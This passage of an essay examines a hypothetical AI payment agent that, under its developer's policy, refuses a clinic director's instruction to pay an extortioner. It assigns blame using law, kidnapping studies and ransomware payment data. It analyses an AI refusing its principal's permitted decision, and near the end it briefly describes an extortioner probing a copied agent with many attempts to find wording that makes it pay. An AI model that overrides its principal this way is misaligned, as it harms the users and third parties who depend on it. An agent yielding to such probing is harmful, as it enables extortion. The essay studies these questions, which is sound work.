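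McMahan allows that one person can sometimes act on another's behalf, and this fairly describes an agent that turns down a demand while the clinic's director is asleep. In that case, the agent's refusal can fairly be treated as the clinic's. But once the director has told the agent to pay, an agent that still refuses is following the developer's wishes against the clinic's, so its refusal can no longer be treated that way.

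### Victims who never agreed to anything

The clinic's consent to the policy counts only against the clinic's own complaint about the developer. The patients didn't choose the agent, and a hostage may never have heard of it. From their point of view, the clinic and the developer agreed to leave other people unprotected when the clinic knowingly accepted the policy the developer sold. The clinic's consent makes it more to blame but does little to excuse the developer to the patients.

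Even if the director was free to refuse, so that the patients lost only a favour, it doesn't follow that the developer was free to prevent that favour. Similarly, the firefighter may have had good reasons not to set up a net, such as more urgent work elsewhere, but those reasons wouldn't have allowed the enemy to pull it away. The clinic may also have owed its patients more than a favour, because it held their records in confidence.

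Telling patients about the policy would help a little, because someone who read a clear notice and had another clinic nearby has a weaker complaint than someone who arrived unconscious in an ambulance. A visitor whom the threatener happens to seize has not agreed to the policy.

### Colombia's attempt to stop ransom payments

Colombia has had a legal dispute over whether to stop people who want to pay ransoms. Its Law 40 of 1993 grew out of a popular initiative with more than a million signatures, after a wave of kidnappings that reached 1,717 in 1991. Article 12, one of the disputed articles reproduced in the Constitutional Court's *Sentencia No. C-542/93* (1993), set a prison term of one to two years for anyone who helped to negotiate a ransom or to arrange insurance against one.

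Other articles restricted the family's access to its money. On learning of a kidnapping, the Prosecutor General had to list the property of the victim's close relatives. They could still use it but needed his permission to sell or pledge it outside their ordinary business. Banks had to report unusual withdrawals and wait up to ten days for his approval. Like the clinic's director, a family might want to pay with its own money and find that somebody else controlled it.

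The court held that property rights can give way to the public interest, but that the state may not require people to sacrifice life or liberty for it, whether their own or someone else's. Following Kant, it reasoned that a person is an end in himself, whom others may not use for general aims unless he freely accepts this.

The court also relied on the criminal code's defence of necessity, which justified an otherwise criminal act if it was the only way to protect someone's rights from a present or imminent danger. The person acting must not have caused the danger, intentionally or carelessly, and must have had no legal duty to face it. The court thought a kidnapped person's family would usually meet these conditions. It added that the constitution requires people to help anyone whose life is in danger, even a stranger, and that someone who pays a ransom is therefore fulfilling a duty.

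The court called the objection that ransoms fund more kidnappings "a half-truth". It reasoned that the hostage was already in danger, while society would be harmed only if the authorities failed to stop the criminals.

The judges let article 12 stand except where a defence such as necessity applied, so the state could still punish someone who joined in for profit or to enrich the kidnappers. They struck down the controls on families' property and on banks, partly because these violated property and privacy rights. They upheld most of the ban on ransom insurance, reasoning that insurers acted for profit. According to the official text published by Función Pública, Colombia's civil service department, the court struck down part of another article in 1994. That article had punished, among others, anyone who knowingly took part in a transaction to fund a ransom.

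Judge Vladimiro Naranjo Mesa accepted the ruling on article 12 but would have kept most of the property controls. He argued that paying is sure to give kidnappers what they want but may not free the hostage. He thought solidarity meant that everyone should refuse together, and he considered this an ordinary duty rather than heroism.

He cited a figure from País Libre, a Colombian foundation, that about 60% of kidnapped people who paid were not returned alive. The government's human rights adviser made a weaker claim, that in more than 60% of cases payment did not guarantee the victim's life or safety. It is unclear what the figure measured. Even if the clinic's extortioner broke his word 60% of the time (*q* = 0.6), paying $200,000 would reduce the patients' expected loss by $800,000.

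Naranjo Mesa also pointed out that kidnappings in early 1993 were 32% lower than a year before. But according to the defence minister's report, which he quoted, the fall began in October 1992, when the law was still a draft, and was partly due to the security forces and a publicity campaign. The Procurator General, who asked the court to strike the law down, suspected that frightened families had stopped reporting kidnappings.

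The ruling concerned what a state may do, so it isn't a precedent against a private developer whose product a clinic chose to buy, but its reasoning is still useful. That reasoning applies most strongly to the hostage variant, where someone's life or liberty is at stake, and constrains the developer less when the harm is mostly financial. Under this reasoning, it also matters whether the person who bears the sacrifice accepted it, and a clinic's signature on a contract doesn't show that the hostage did.

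The condition about carelessness fits the clinic less well. A clinic with weak security might have helped cause the danger, and so might lose the defence of necessity. But preventing the clinic from paying because its security was weak would make the patients suffer for its mistake.

### How the facts change each party's blame

The table compares the clinic case with three variants. In the clinic case, we assume the developer never mentioned the policy. The extortioner's blame stays the same throughout, since blaming others doesn't reduce it. The agent and the victims bear no blame. The entries for the developer assume that deterrence doesn't justify the policy, and those for the clinic assume that its security was reasonable. Careless security would add to the clinic's blame in every row.

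| Case | Threatener | Developer | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic case: the agent has sole control and the clinic doesn't know the policy | Fully to blame | Heavily to blame, for secretly blocking a payment with the clinic's own money | Slightly to blame, for having no other way to pay |
| The clinic knew the policy and still gave the agent sole control | Fully to blame | Less to blame towards the clinic, but still heavily towards the patients | Heavily to blame, for accepting a risk on the patients' behalf |
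| The agent says at once that it won't pay, and the clinic has another account and three days, but the director lets the deadline pass | Fully to blame | Slightly to blame, since it did little more than withhold its tool | Heavily to blame, for failing to make a payment it could have made |
| A hostage has six hours left, and the developer could release the money at little cost but ignores the director's call | Fully to blame | More to blame than in any other row, for keeping the block in place once it knew who would suffer | Slightly to blame, for having no other way to pay |

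## Is a threatener who knew the AI would refuse more to blame?

The extortioner in the clinic case is fully to blame for publishing the records, even if others are also at fault. Suppose one extortioner knows nothing about the clinic's agent and thinks there is a 90% chance of payment. Another has read and believes the developer's published refusal policy, and puts the chance at 5%. Both will publish if the agent refuses. The second seems worse, because he makes a demand he expects to fail and so comes close to choosing the harm for its own sake.

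The figures support this up to a point. Let *r* again be the extortioner's estimate of the chance of payment, and suppose he is certain to publish the records after a refusal and delete them after a payment. By making the demand, he expects to gain *r* × $200,000 and exposes the patients to an expected loss of (1 − *r*) × $2 million. If *r* is 0.9, he expects to gain $180,000 and the patients' expected loss is $200,000. If *r* is 0.05, he expects to gain $10,000 and their expected loss is $1.9 million.

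But this is a difference between their demands. By the time either extortioner publishes, he knows that the agent has refused and this clinic won't pay. Each could still drop the threat, but each deliberately does the same $2 million of harm. If the one who read the policy is more to blame, it must be because he made the demand at such a high risk to the patients, or because of what his knowledge shows about his reasons.

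### Intending harm only if the target refuses

An extortioner who expected payment might say that he never intended to hurt anyone. Lawyers call his state of mind conditional intention, meaning that he planned to cause harm only if he wasn't paid. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a man and his armed accomplice stole cars by following drivers until they parked. The accomplice then threatened to shoot each driver unless the driver handed over the keys. The accomplice testified that they planned to take the cars without harming anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time".

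The federal carjacking statute required an "intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". Holloway argued that this meant an intent to harm the driver whatever the driver did. Seven of the nine justices held instead that it was enough if, when he demanded or took the car, he intended to kill or seriously harm the driver if necessary to get it. A robber still has that intent if he offers to spare a victim who meets a condition he has no right to impose. The majority relied on an Illinois case from 1912, in which a union organiser pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and quit work. The worker's compliance didn't show that the organiser had no intent to kill.

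The majority also cited the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American legislatures, under which a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law aims to prevent. For example, someone who picks up a coat and plans to keep it only if it is his own doesn't intend to steal. An extortioner who will delete the records if the clinic pays can't use this exception, because the law aims to prevent the extorted payment too.

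To convict a robber under the carjacking statute, prosecutors must prove that he would at least have tried to harm the driver if he had needed to, so bluffing isn't enough.

*Holloway* interprets a single statute about violence, so it is closer to the hostage variant than to a threat to publish records. The majority also acknowledged that courts in North Carolina and Ohio had taken the opposite view of conditional intent. But the majority's reasoning depends on what the threatener planned, so it would apply equally if an AI agent received the demand. On that reasoning, knowing the refusal policy adds nothing to the extortioner's intent, because he intended to publish if the agent refused, whether he expected payment or refusal.

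Justice Scalia's dissent gives expectations a larger role. He argued that in ordinary English nobody "intends" to do something that depends on an event they hope won't happen and don't regard as virtually certain. Someone with a seriously ill friend doesn't say "I intend to go to his funeral next week". But Scalia accepted that a remote contingency doesn't stop a plan from being an intention. A man can intend to go to Louisiana for Christmas even though some disaster might prevent it. An extortioner who is almost sure of a refusal is more like the traveller, because publication is his plan and payment is the remote contingency. So Scalia would probably have distinguished between the two extortioners, provided that the one who read the policy believed it.

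The dispute matters most when the target gives in, or when the police arrest the threatener before he acts. In the clinic case, the extortioner has already uploaded 5,000 records, so showing that he meant to do it doesn't require a theory of conditional intention.

### What knowledge of the policy adds in court

Knowledge of the policy could still affect the sentence. Under the carjacking statute quoted in *Holloway*, the maximum was 15 years in prison, rising to 25 if the victim suffered serious bodily injury and to life or the death penalty if someone died. These maximums depend on what happened to the victim, not on how likely the robber thought resistance was. A judge could perhaps treat the extortioner's knowledge as a sign of planning when choosing a sentence within a range like this.

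The threatener's knowledge that the AI would refuse is more useful as proof of what he intended. Scalia complained that it is extremely hard to establish what a defendant would have done if something he hoped to avoid had happened. Suppose the police arrest the extortioner before he publishes, and find the developer's policy on his computer with a note that the clinic's agent never pays. His claim that he was bluffing would be less believable, because a bluff earns nothing unless the target gives in. He would also struggle to claim that he had never thought about what to do after a refusal. A downloaded copy of the policy without the note would prove much less, since he may not have read or believed it.

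### Four threateners who have read the policy

One extortioner reads the policy and doubts that the AI will follow it. His doubt may be reasonable, because developers admit that their models don't always behave as described. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, but it warns in the preface that they might not always live up to the document. OpenAI (2025) makes a similar admission in its equivalent document, the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) provide some evidence in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, which presents tests of how well models follow the Spec. An extortioner who remains unsure might put *r* at 0.5, which gives him an expected gain of $100,000 and the patients an expected loss of $1 million. He is gambling with their privacy much as an ordinary extortioner does. His doubt doesn't excuse publishing, because the AI's refusal has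 already resolved it.

Another extortioner wants to test whether the agent really refuses. He learns that from its response to the demand, so publishing the records afterward adds nothing to the test. If he publishes to find out whether the agent will give way next time, after seeing him carry out a threat, he is using 5,000 people in an experiment. A tester who always meant to delete the records is bluffing. He wrongs the clinic by threatening it, but he doesn't intend to publish if the agent refuses.

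A third extortioner is building a reputation. He knows this clinic won't pay, but he publishes so that other clinics, whose directors control their own money, will pay him later. The patients' suffering matters to him only as advertising. He may even have picked this clinic because its agent was sure to refuse, so he could show that he carries out his threats. In that case he wanted the refusal, and even Scalia would presumably agree that he intended the harm. His knowledge of the policy makes him considerably worse, because he used it to choose victims whom nobody could protect by paying.

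"Choosing the harm for its own sake" fits only an extortioner who acts from spite. Suppose he hates the clinic and would publish the records even if it paid, so *p* and *q* are both 1. Paying would have cost the clinic $200,000 and saved the patients nothing, so the patients can't complain that the developer's policy caused their loss. But if he never expected payment and would have kept his word after receiving it, the refusal still made a difference of $2 million.

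Knowing about the policy therefore adds most to a threatener's blame when he uses that knowledge to choose his victims, and adds almost nothing when he doesn't believe the AI will refuse.

### Does a refusal provoke the threatener?

One could also argue that defying a threatener provokes him and so makes him less to blame for what he does. Volokh discusses cases in which a man threatens to kill a woman if she leaves him, she leaves, and he kills her. Some courts would treat her defiance as a reason to reduce his crime from murder to voluntary manslaughter. Similarly, after the Supreme Court's rulings on flag burning, some people called for much lighter punishments for beating up flag burners. A lawyer for the clinic's extortioner could say that the agent wouldn't even negotiate, that the developer had boasted about this, and that the extortioner lost his temper.

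Volokh is inclined to reject such reductions altogether. He argues that a right to defy criminals should include equal legal protection against their retaliation. It would also be strange for a criminal to get a lighter sentence because he had made a demand first. A man who published the records without warning would get the full sentence, while one who had first tried to extort $200,000 could say that the clinic provoked him.

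The argument from provocation is even weaker when the harm falls on third parties. The patients had not defied anyone, unlike the women in Volokh's cases, who had defied the men who killed them. An extortioner who announced in advance what he would do after a refusal can't convincingly claim that the refusal made him lose control. If he had also read the policy, he can't say that the refusal surprised him, so his knowledge removes what little excuse he had.

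The developer's blame depends partly on why it published the policy. Volokh notes that the law sometimes distinguishes between people who know that their conduct is likely to trigger violence and people who act in order to trigger it. Under the Model Penal Code, for example, someone who provokes an attack in order to kill or seriously injure the attacker loses the right to use deadly force in self-defence. Volokh is sceptical of tests based on purpose, especially for speech, but the distinction is useful here. A developer that publishes its policy to discourage threats merely knows that some extortioner may act anyway. It would be much more to blame if it dared extortioners to attack a client to get publicity for its product, but that would not reduce the extortioner's blame.

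### Fair notice

The developer could reply that the extortioner had fair warning. In "The Doomsday Machine" (1980), Larry Alexander considers automatic devices that inflict severe harm on wrongdoers who have been warned. If they can easily avoid the harm by not committing the offence, it is hard to see what complaint they have, even when the penalty is out of proportion to the offence. Warren Quinn also imagines automatic penalties in "The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish" (1985). He argues that people may protect themselves by creating a real threat of punishment, and that the right to punish comes from this right to threaten.

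A published refusal policy resembles one of these devices, because the developer sets it up in advance and it operates without a new decision. But a warning matters in Alexander's and Quinn's cases because the penalty harms the person who receives it. The agent's refusal takes nothing from the extortioner, and he has no right to the $200,000, so he would have no complaint about the refusal even without notice.

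After a refusal, the harm falls on the patients, who did nothing wrong and could not have avoided it by behaving better. The harm also isn't automatic, because the extortioner still has to decide to publish. So giving him fair notice that the AI would refuse can't justify the patients' loss. Fair notice would be more relevant for, say, an agent that automatically reported every extortioner to the police.

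### What publication does to the developer's position

A developer that defends refusal as a deterrent has to make the policy known, though whether notice deters anyone in practice is an empirical question. Publication also lets a clinic choose another product or arrange another way to pay. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework for how models should behave. A client that found a refusal policy in such a document could fairly plan around it.

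Publishing the policy puts the developer at a disadvantage because it creates written evidence of what the developer foresaw. A company that announces its agents will refuse extortioners can hardly claim it never imagined one carrying out a threat. But keeping the policy secret wouldn't make the developer less to blame, because it would have foreseen the same harm and denied its clients a chance to prepare.

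Foreseeing a harm is also different from intending it. A boast that the agent never pays is evidence only that the developer foresaw the harm. The published policy is also evidence of care if it explains why the developer expects refusal to prevent more harm than it causes, and what the developer has done for those who may suffer.

Warning the patients about a particular threat is harder. Volokh observes that warnings seem like a small burden, but a legal duty to tell others that a criminal is targeting you can invade your privacy and lead people to avoid you. He agrees with a court's ruling that a woman had no duty to warn her date about a violently jealous ex-boyfriend. A general notice that a clinic's software doesn't pay ransoms is much less of a burden, because it doesn't identify the clinic as anyone's target. It also helps the patients less, because they can't tell from it when they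 are in danger.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Neither Anthropic's guidance on weighing harms nor OpenAI's rules for conflicting instructions contains a refusal policy for threats. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the constitution, released in January 2026, shifted from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, alongside some hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense in certain situations, including those where a lack of firm commitments would "create exploitable incentives for manipulation", a reason that supporters of refusal would recognise. But it makes this point generally and doesn't apply it there to extortion, so an extortioner couldn't infer from it that an agent built on Claude would refuse to pay.

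Anthropic generally treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that Claude makes easier but someone else freely commits, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one whose student does. Whether Claude is the proximate cause is one of several factors, along with how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. This doesn't settle the clinic case, because any crimes that a payment funds would also be a criminal's free choice. Anthropic also says that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

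An operator, Anthropic's term for a company that builds a product on Claude, could write its own refusal policy into the agent's instructions. Claude should usually follow an operator's instructions over a user's, but not if that means keeping users from help they urgently need or causing significant harm to third parties. An agent built on Claude might therefore have grounds to disobey the policy in the hostage variant. By default, it should also tell the director what it can't help with so that he can look elsewhere, and refer him to emergency services if someone's life is at risk.

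OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules highest, followed by its other instructions, then those of companies that build on its models, and then those of users. A company could therefore add a refusal policy that overrides the director, and OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of such instructions. OpenAI generally gives these companies broad latitude, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. Competition may protect the clinic, which can buy another product, but it does little for the patients, who aren't the customers. OpenAI also tells its models to default to inaction when two of its fixed rules conflict. For a payment agent, inaction means not paying, so such a conflict could produce a refusal even if nobody had written a policy on threats.

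These rules come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since updated. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes in December 2025 and August 2026 that concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, along with smaller edits. The notes don't mention threats or extortion.

Even an extortioner who had read all of this might not know how a particular agent would respond. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, points out that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, may change quickly, and that Anthropic shares its prompts while other companies keep theirs private.

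The clinic director might be even less well informed. Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic considers its constitution inaccessible to users and the public, it should have produced a version better suited to them. A professional extortioner has good reason to study a long document written mainly for an AI model, but a clinic director buying payment software doesn't. A refusal policy published only in that document would therefore be weak evidence that the clinic had accepted it.

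## Does refusing to pay lead to fewer threats?

Developers who defend refusal policies as a deterrent assume that extortioners make fewer threats when they expect a refusal. That may be true, but extortioners might instead make just as many threats and aim them at people who are more likely to pay. The clinic's patients benefit either way, but in the second case another clinic's patients are put at risk. The best evidence comes from kidnapping, and it is stronger for the claim that paying encourages kidnappers than for the claim that refusing discourages them.

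### What the kidnapping studies found

The US government has refused to make concessions to terrorist hostage-takers since 1973. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) reviewed the policy's record for the research organisation RAND and found little evidence that it reduces kidnappings. A University of Maryland database lists 356 kidnapped Americans: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 between 2010 and 2016. That is about eight a year, and the totals rose and fell with wars and crime waves in places like Lebanon and Colombia, so any effect of the policy is very hard to detect.

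The main evidence for deterrence comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared the United States and United Kingdom with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms. They modelled the number of kidnappings each month as varying randomly around an underlying rate, and estimated when that rate changed. They concluded that concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013. Sandler told Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, that governments that give in are "essentially trading one for one", because each release leads to roughly one more abduction.

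New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reached the opposite conclusion. The think tank used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Of these, 225 were American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British. The American and British governments refuse to pay, but their citizens aren't rare in this list, which suggests that refusing doesn't protect them. However, these raw counts don't adjust for how many people from each country were living or travelling where kidnappers operate, and there are a lot of Americans abroad.

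### Why the studies disagree

New America studied whose citizens kidnappers took, while Brandt and his colleagues studied how many more hostages kidnappers would have taken if they had won more concessions. Americans could be the most frequent victims and still be kidnapped less often than they would have been under a different policy. Sandler himself expects Americans to remain the top target whatever their government does.

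The countries' behaviour also differed less than their policies. According to the figures Jenkins reproduces from the 2016 study, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of American cases in 2001–2013, compared with 23.8% for the ten countries that reportedly pay. Before 2001 the American figure was 23.1%, higher than the 20.2% for those ten countries. Other governments had sometimes made concessions to free Americans, and the Reagan administration had secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. So the study is better evidence about the effects of kidnappers winning concessions than about the effects of a government announcing that they won't get any.

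Some kidnappers don't know who they have caught. Peter Bergen, who worked on the New America study, described American captives as "a target of opportunity" in an interview excerpted in New America's *Should the U.S. Government Pay Ransom Money?* (2017). If kidnappers take whoever is within reach, a French ransom encourages them to take Americans too, and an American refusal slightly protects the French. Comparing countries would then miss most of the effect of both policies.

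Other kidnappers know the policy but have no reason to care about it. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, and Jenkins thinks most of them were criminal gangs who wanted money. These gangs will take money from a family or an employer, and the US government has never stopped private people from paying. Terrorists may want publicity, or may make a demand they know will be refused so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government.

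Jenkins admits he is on "soft ground", but he thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the US ambassador in 1969, and guerrillas later got 40 released for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused to make concessions, and kidnappings continued there too. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in both countries, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible. In the United States families routinely paid, but kidnapping stayed uncommon because kidnappers were so likely to go to prison.

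Argentina is the clearest example of displacement. Its government refused to pay, so guerrillas switched their targets from officials to company executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may well have protected officials, but the guerrillas were still paid.

### What happens to the hostages

The harm from refusing to pay is easier to see than the benefit. In New America's database, jihadist groups freed 81% of the hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 25% of the Americans and 33% of the British. Of the hostages Islamic State held in Syria, 14 of the 16 continental Europeans came home, but none of the four Americans did.

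Refusing to pay probably explains only part of this gap. Jihadists also had reason to kill citizens of countries that were bombing them. A 2015 West Point study, which Jenkins summarises, found that jihadist captors killed 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6%. The British government's policy was the same for both groups, although private ransoms may have saved some of the hostages held by other kidnappers. This suggests that in the hostage variant of the clinic case, *p*, the chance of harm after a refusal, depends heavily on who makes the threat, and that a developer writing a general policy can't know *p* in advance.

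### Fewer victims of data extortion are paying

Ransomware gangs lock an organisation's files, steal them, or do both, then demand money. Gangs that only steal data are closest to the clinic's extortioner. Most of the figures on who pays come from companies that sell help with ransomware.

Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reported that a record low share of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026, including only 15% of those whose data was stolen but not encrypted. A Coveware specialist told ASCII.jp, a Japanese technology site, that the overall rate was 19%. It had been 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* cites a much steeper fall reported by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. But a Sophos survey (2026) shows hardly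 any change, and IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports an increase among cases handled by the consultancy S-RM.

| Who collected the figures | Whose cases | Share that paid | What the collector sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own clients | 23% in late 2025, 19% in mid-2026 | Incident response; its owner, Veeam, sells backup software |
| Chainalysis, in TechRadar | Payments visible on blockchains, set against known attacks | 78.9% in 2022, 62.8% in 2024, 28% in 2025 | Blockchain analysis |
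| Sophos | Surveyed organisations whose data was encrypted | 48% in 2026, against a four-year average of about 50% | Security products |
| S-RM, in IDM | Incidents it responded to | 14% in 2024, 24% in 2025 | Incident response and security advice |

Some of the disagreement arises because Sophos counts only victims with encrypted data, who may need to pay to get back to work. The Chainalysis series is harder to explain. TechRadar reports that the number of payments was roughly flat in 2025 while attacks rose by 50%, which would bring the rate down from 62.8% to about 42%, not 28%. Either payments fell more than that suggests or the counting method changed. The Coveware figures are probably the best guide to the clinic's situation because they separate out data theft, but victims who hire a specialist negotiator may not be typical.

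### Attacks have gone up anyway

Claimed ransomware attacks have risen while the payment rate has fallen, whereas both should have fallen if refusal worked as a simple deterrent. The security firm Check Point counted 2,830 victims on gangs' leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, its highest quarterly count, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in three months. Comparitech found 2,627 claimed attacks in the same quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, though the organisations concerned had confirmed only 247 of them (Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026)).

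Leak sites are a poor measure of attacks, because gangs use them to pressure victims who haven't paid. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations and list only those that refuse to pay. If the share that pays falls from 60% to 20%, the number of victims listed doubles from 400 to 800, even though the number of attacks is the same. Some of the recent increase in listings could be due to fewer victims paying.

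Attacks have also become easier and cheaper. Researchers at Nord Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), think a big part of the rise comes from the shift to stealing data without encrypting it, which lets one group hit many victims with less effort. They also think police action held attacks down in 2025 and that the gangs have since recovered. The price of basic access to a hacked company network fell from an average of about $1,427 in early 2023 to under $500 by the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026).

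An extortioner who spends $500 on access to each clinic and demands $200,000 recovers that cost if one clinic in 400 pays, so *r*, the chance of payment, has to fall below 0.25% before buying access becomes unprofitable. His other costs and the risk of arrest raise the threshold, but a payment rate of 15% or 19% is still far above it.

Victims who do pay may also pay more. Multiplying Coveware's payment rate by its average payment gives about $87,000 per case in the third quarter of 2025 and about $357,000 in the second quarter of 2026. A few very large payments, many of them from law firms, caused the increase, while the median payment rose only from $140,000 to $150,000. Still, the increase shows how gangs could earn more even when most victims refuse to pay.

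In 2021 the gang CL0P stole data from more than 100 organisations through a flaw in one widely used product. Coveware estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that close to a quarter of them paid, probably bringing in tens of millions of dollars. Coveware thinks such campaigns now work less well, but CL0P has persisted, running its fifth in late 2025.

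This shows that a large fall in payments isn't enough to reduce attacks that cost so little to carry out. Refusal may still have an effect, because there might have been even more attacks if victims had kept paying at the old rate.

There are also signs that gangs are shifting to other targets. Coveware expected gangs receiving fewer payments to go after larger organisations, and the campaign against law firms fits that prediction. The specialist who spoke to ASCII.jp warned that the total paid to criminals may even be rising.

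### What happens after a refusal, and after a payment

The state government of Berlin refused a demand for 30 bitcoin, about $2.3 million, and the gang Rhysida published more than five terabytes of data, including citizens' personal information. Like the clinic's patients, those citizens were harmed by a threat they had no chance to respond to. The Swiss train maker Stadler Rail refused to pay $12.3 million, and its attackers also published the data they had stolen. Two cases can't establish how often refusal leads to publication, but they make the clinic case's assumption that *p* = 1 look reasonable for gangs of this kind.

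The assumption that *q* = 0, meaning that paying prevents publication, looks much worse. When police took over the systems of the gang LockBit in 2024, they found data that it had promised to delete. The software company Klue was attacked in June 2026 and reportedly paid, but a second group had kept samples of its customers' data and went on making threats. MIP Holdings, a South African technology firm, paid a gang called The Gentlemen, which then began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too. Coveware thinks doubts like these are an important reason why fewer victims pay. If so, some of the fall in payments comes from victims deciding that they would get nothing for their money, which has little to do with deterrence.

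### Do payment bans work?

Legal bans on ransom payments have had disappointing results so far, even though a ban should be more convincing than a promise not to pay, because the target can't change its mind so easily. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a time "with little apparent effect", and he suspects that bans drive negotiations underground. Kidnappings in Colombia fell in early 1993, but this is weak evidence that the ban worked, since the fall began before the ban became law.

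There seems to be no good measurement of the effects of banning public bodies from paying ransomware demands. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026), a French-language blog post, credits bans in North Carolina and the United Kingdom with speeding up refusals, but doesn't compare attacks or payments before and after. It draws on 1,748 cases in which the victim's decision became public. Victims paid in only 244 of these, but those who pay have good reasons to keep quiet. In the Sophos survey, 72% of state and local government bodies paid, more than in any other sector. That figure combines many places with different rules, so it doesn't show that bans fail, but it suggests that gangs still have little reason to stop attacking governments in general.

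A useful study would compare similar public bodies with and without a ban on paying ransoms, and count attempted attacks as well as payments. But a gang that picks its victims by how easy they are to break into might not notice which ones are banned from paying.

### Robbery and the time-lock safe

Shops use something close to a refusal policy when they keep little cash in the till, put the rest in a time-lock safe, and post a notice saying staff can't open it. Clarke and McGrath (1990) found that robberies of Australian betting shops fell substantially after the shops adopted cash limits and time-lock safes. Robberies of American bus drivers dropped sharply when bus companies introduced exact fares and drivers stopped carrying change. Businesses tend to adopt several such measures together, so the effect of the notice alone is hard to determine.

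A cash limit works partly because the robber gets little even if the clerk does everything he asks. The clinic's agent leaves the $200,000 in the account, so the extortioner can still hope to get it. The time lock is a better comparison, since hurting the clerk won't open the safe any sooner, but only if nobody else can release the clinic's money. If the director has another account, or the developer gives in when a customer pleads, the extortioner has a reason to keep threatening.

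Research on injuries is harder to apply to refusals to pay. Tark and Kleck (2004) used a large American crime survey and found that victims who resisted were seldom injured afterwards, and that when a victim had both resisted and been hurt, the injury had usually come first. But the survey couldn't include victims who were killed, and Zimring and Zuehl's study of Chicago robberies (1986) found that active resistance was far more common in fatal robberies. Both studies are mostly about people who fought, shouted or ran, which is different from a clerk calmly saying that the safe won't open or a payment agent refusing to pay.

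### When refusal deters, and what AI might change

According to Jenkins, refusal deters only threateners who know of the policy, believe it, and want what the target refuses to give. Whether refusal also reduces threats overall depends on what other targets those threateners have.

AI could make a refusal policy much better known, since all the clients of one agent share its reputation. But the extortioner also has to know which agent the clinic uses, and according to Check Point, attackers choose most victims based on accessibility and opportunity. For now, a gang may not discover the policy until it has stolen the records, when making the demand takes almost no extra effort. This could change if attackers use AI to research their targets before breaking in.

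AI might make the most difference to what extortioners believe. An extortioner could buy a copy of the agent and test it with a thousand extortion attempts without hurting anyone, which he couldn't do with a human director. If it refuses every time in *n* independent trials, he can be about 95% confident that it pays less than 3/*n* of the time. So 1,200 refusals in a row would bring his estimate of *r* down to roughly 0.25%, the level at which buying access stops being worthwhile. The trials would have to resemble a real attack, and he would also have to believe that the clinic had no other way to pay. Testing could also help him extort clinics, because if he finds wording that makes the agent pay, he can use it against every clinic that has the same agent until the developer fixes the fault.

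Making refusal better known or more reliable doesn't deter people who threaten out of spite or for publicity, because they aren't after the money. AI may worsen this problem by making threats easier, so that people with weaker motives also issue them.

The effect on other targets depends mostly on how many clinics use the agent. Suppose a tenth of clinics have an agent that never pays, the rest always pay, and an extortioner can attack 100 clinics a year. If he can't tell them apart, about ten of his targets refuse and he loses a tenth of his income, which is unlikely to put him out of business. Patients of those ten clinics are harmed when he carries out his threats, while the small deterrent benefit is spread over everyone. If he can tell them apart, he attacks 100 clinics that pay. The refusing clinics are safe, but there are as many threats as before. He starts to run out of profitable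 targets only when most clinics refuse, and a developer with a small share of the market can't bring that about alone.

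## Can a refusal policy be justified if a particular refusal leads to harm?

A refusal policy that deters most extortionists will still fail to deter some, and each failure may leave someone worse off than if the AI had given in. The developer can defend the policy by arguing that it prevents more harm than it causes. Even if it does, that may be little comfort to the people harmed, who may not be the ones the policy benefits.

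### How far attacks would have to fall

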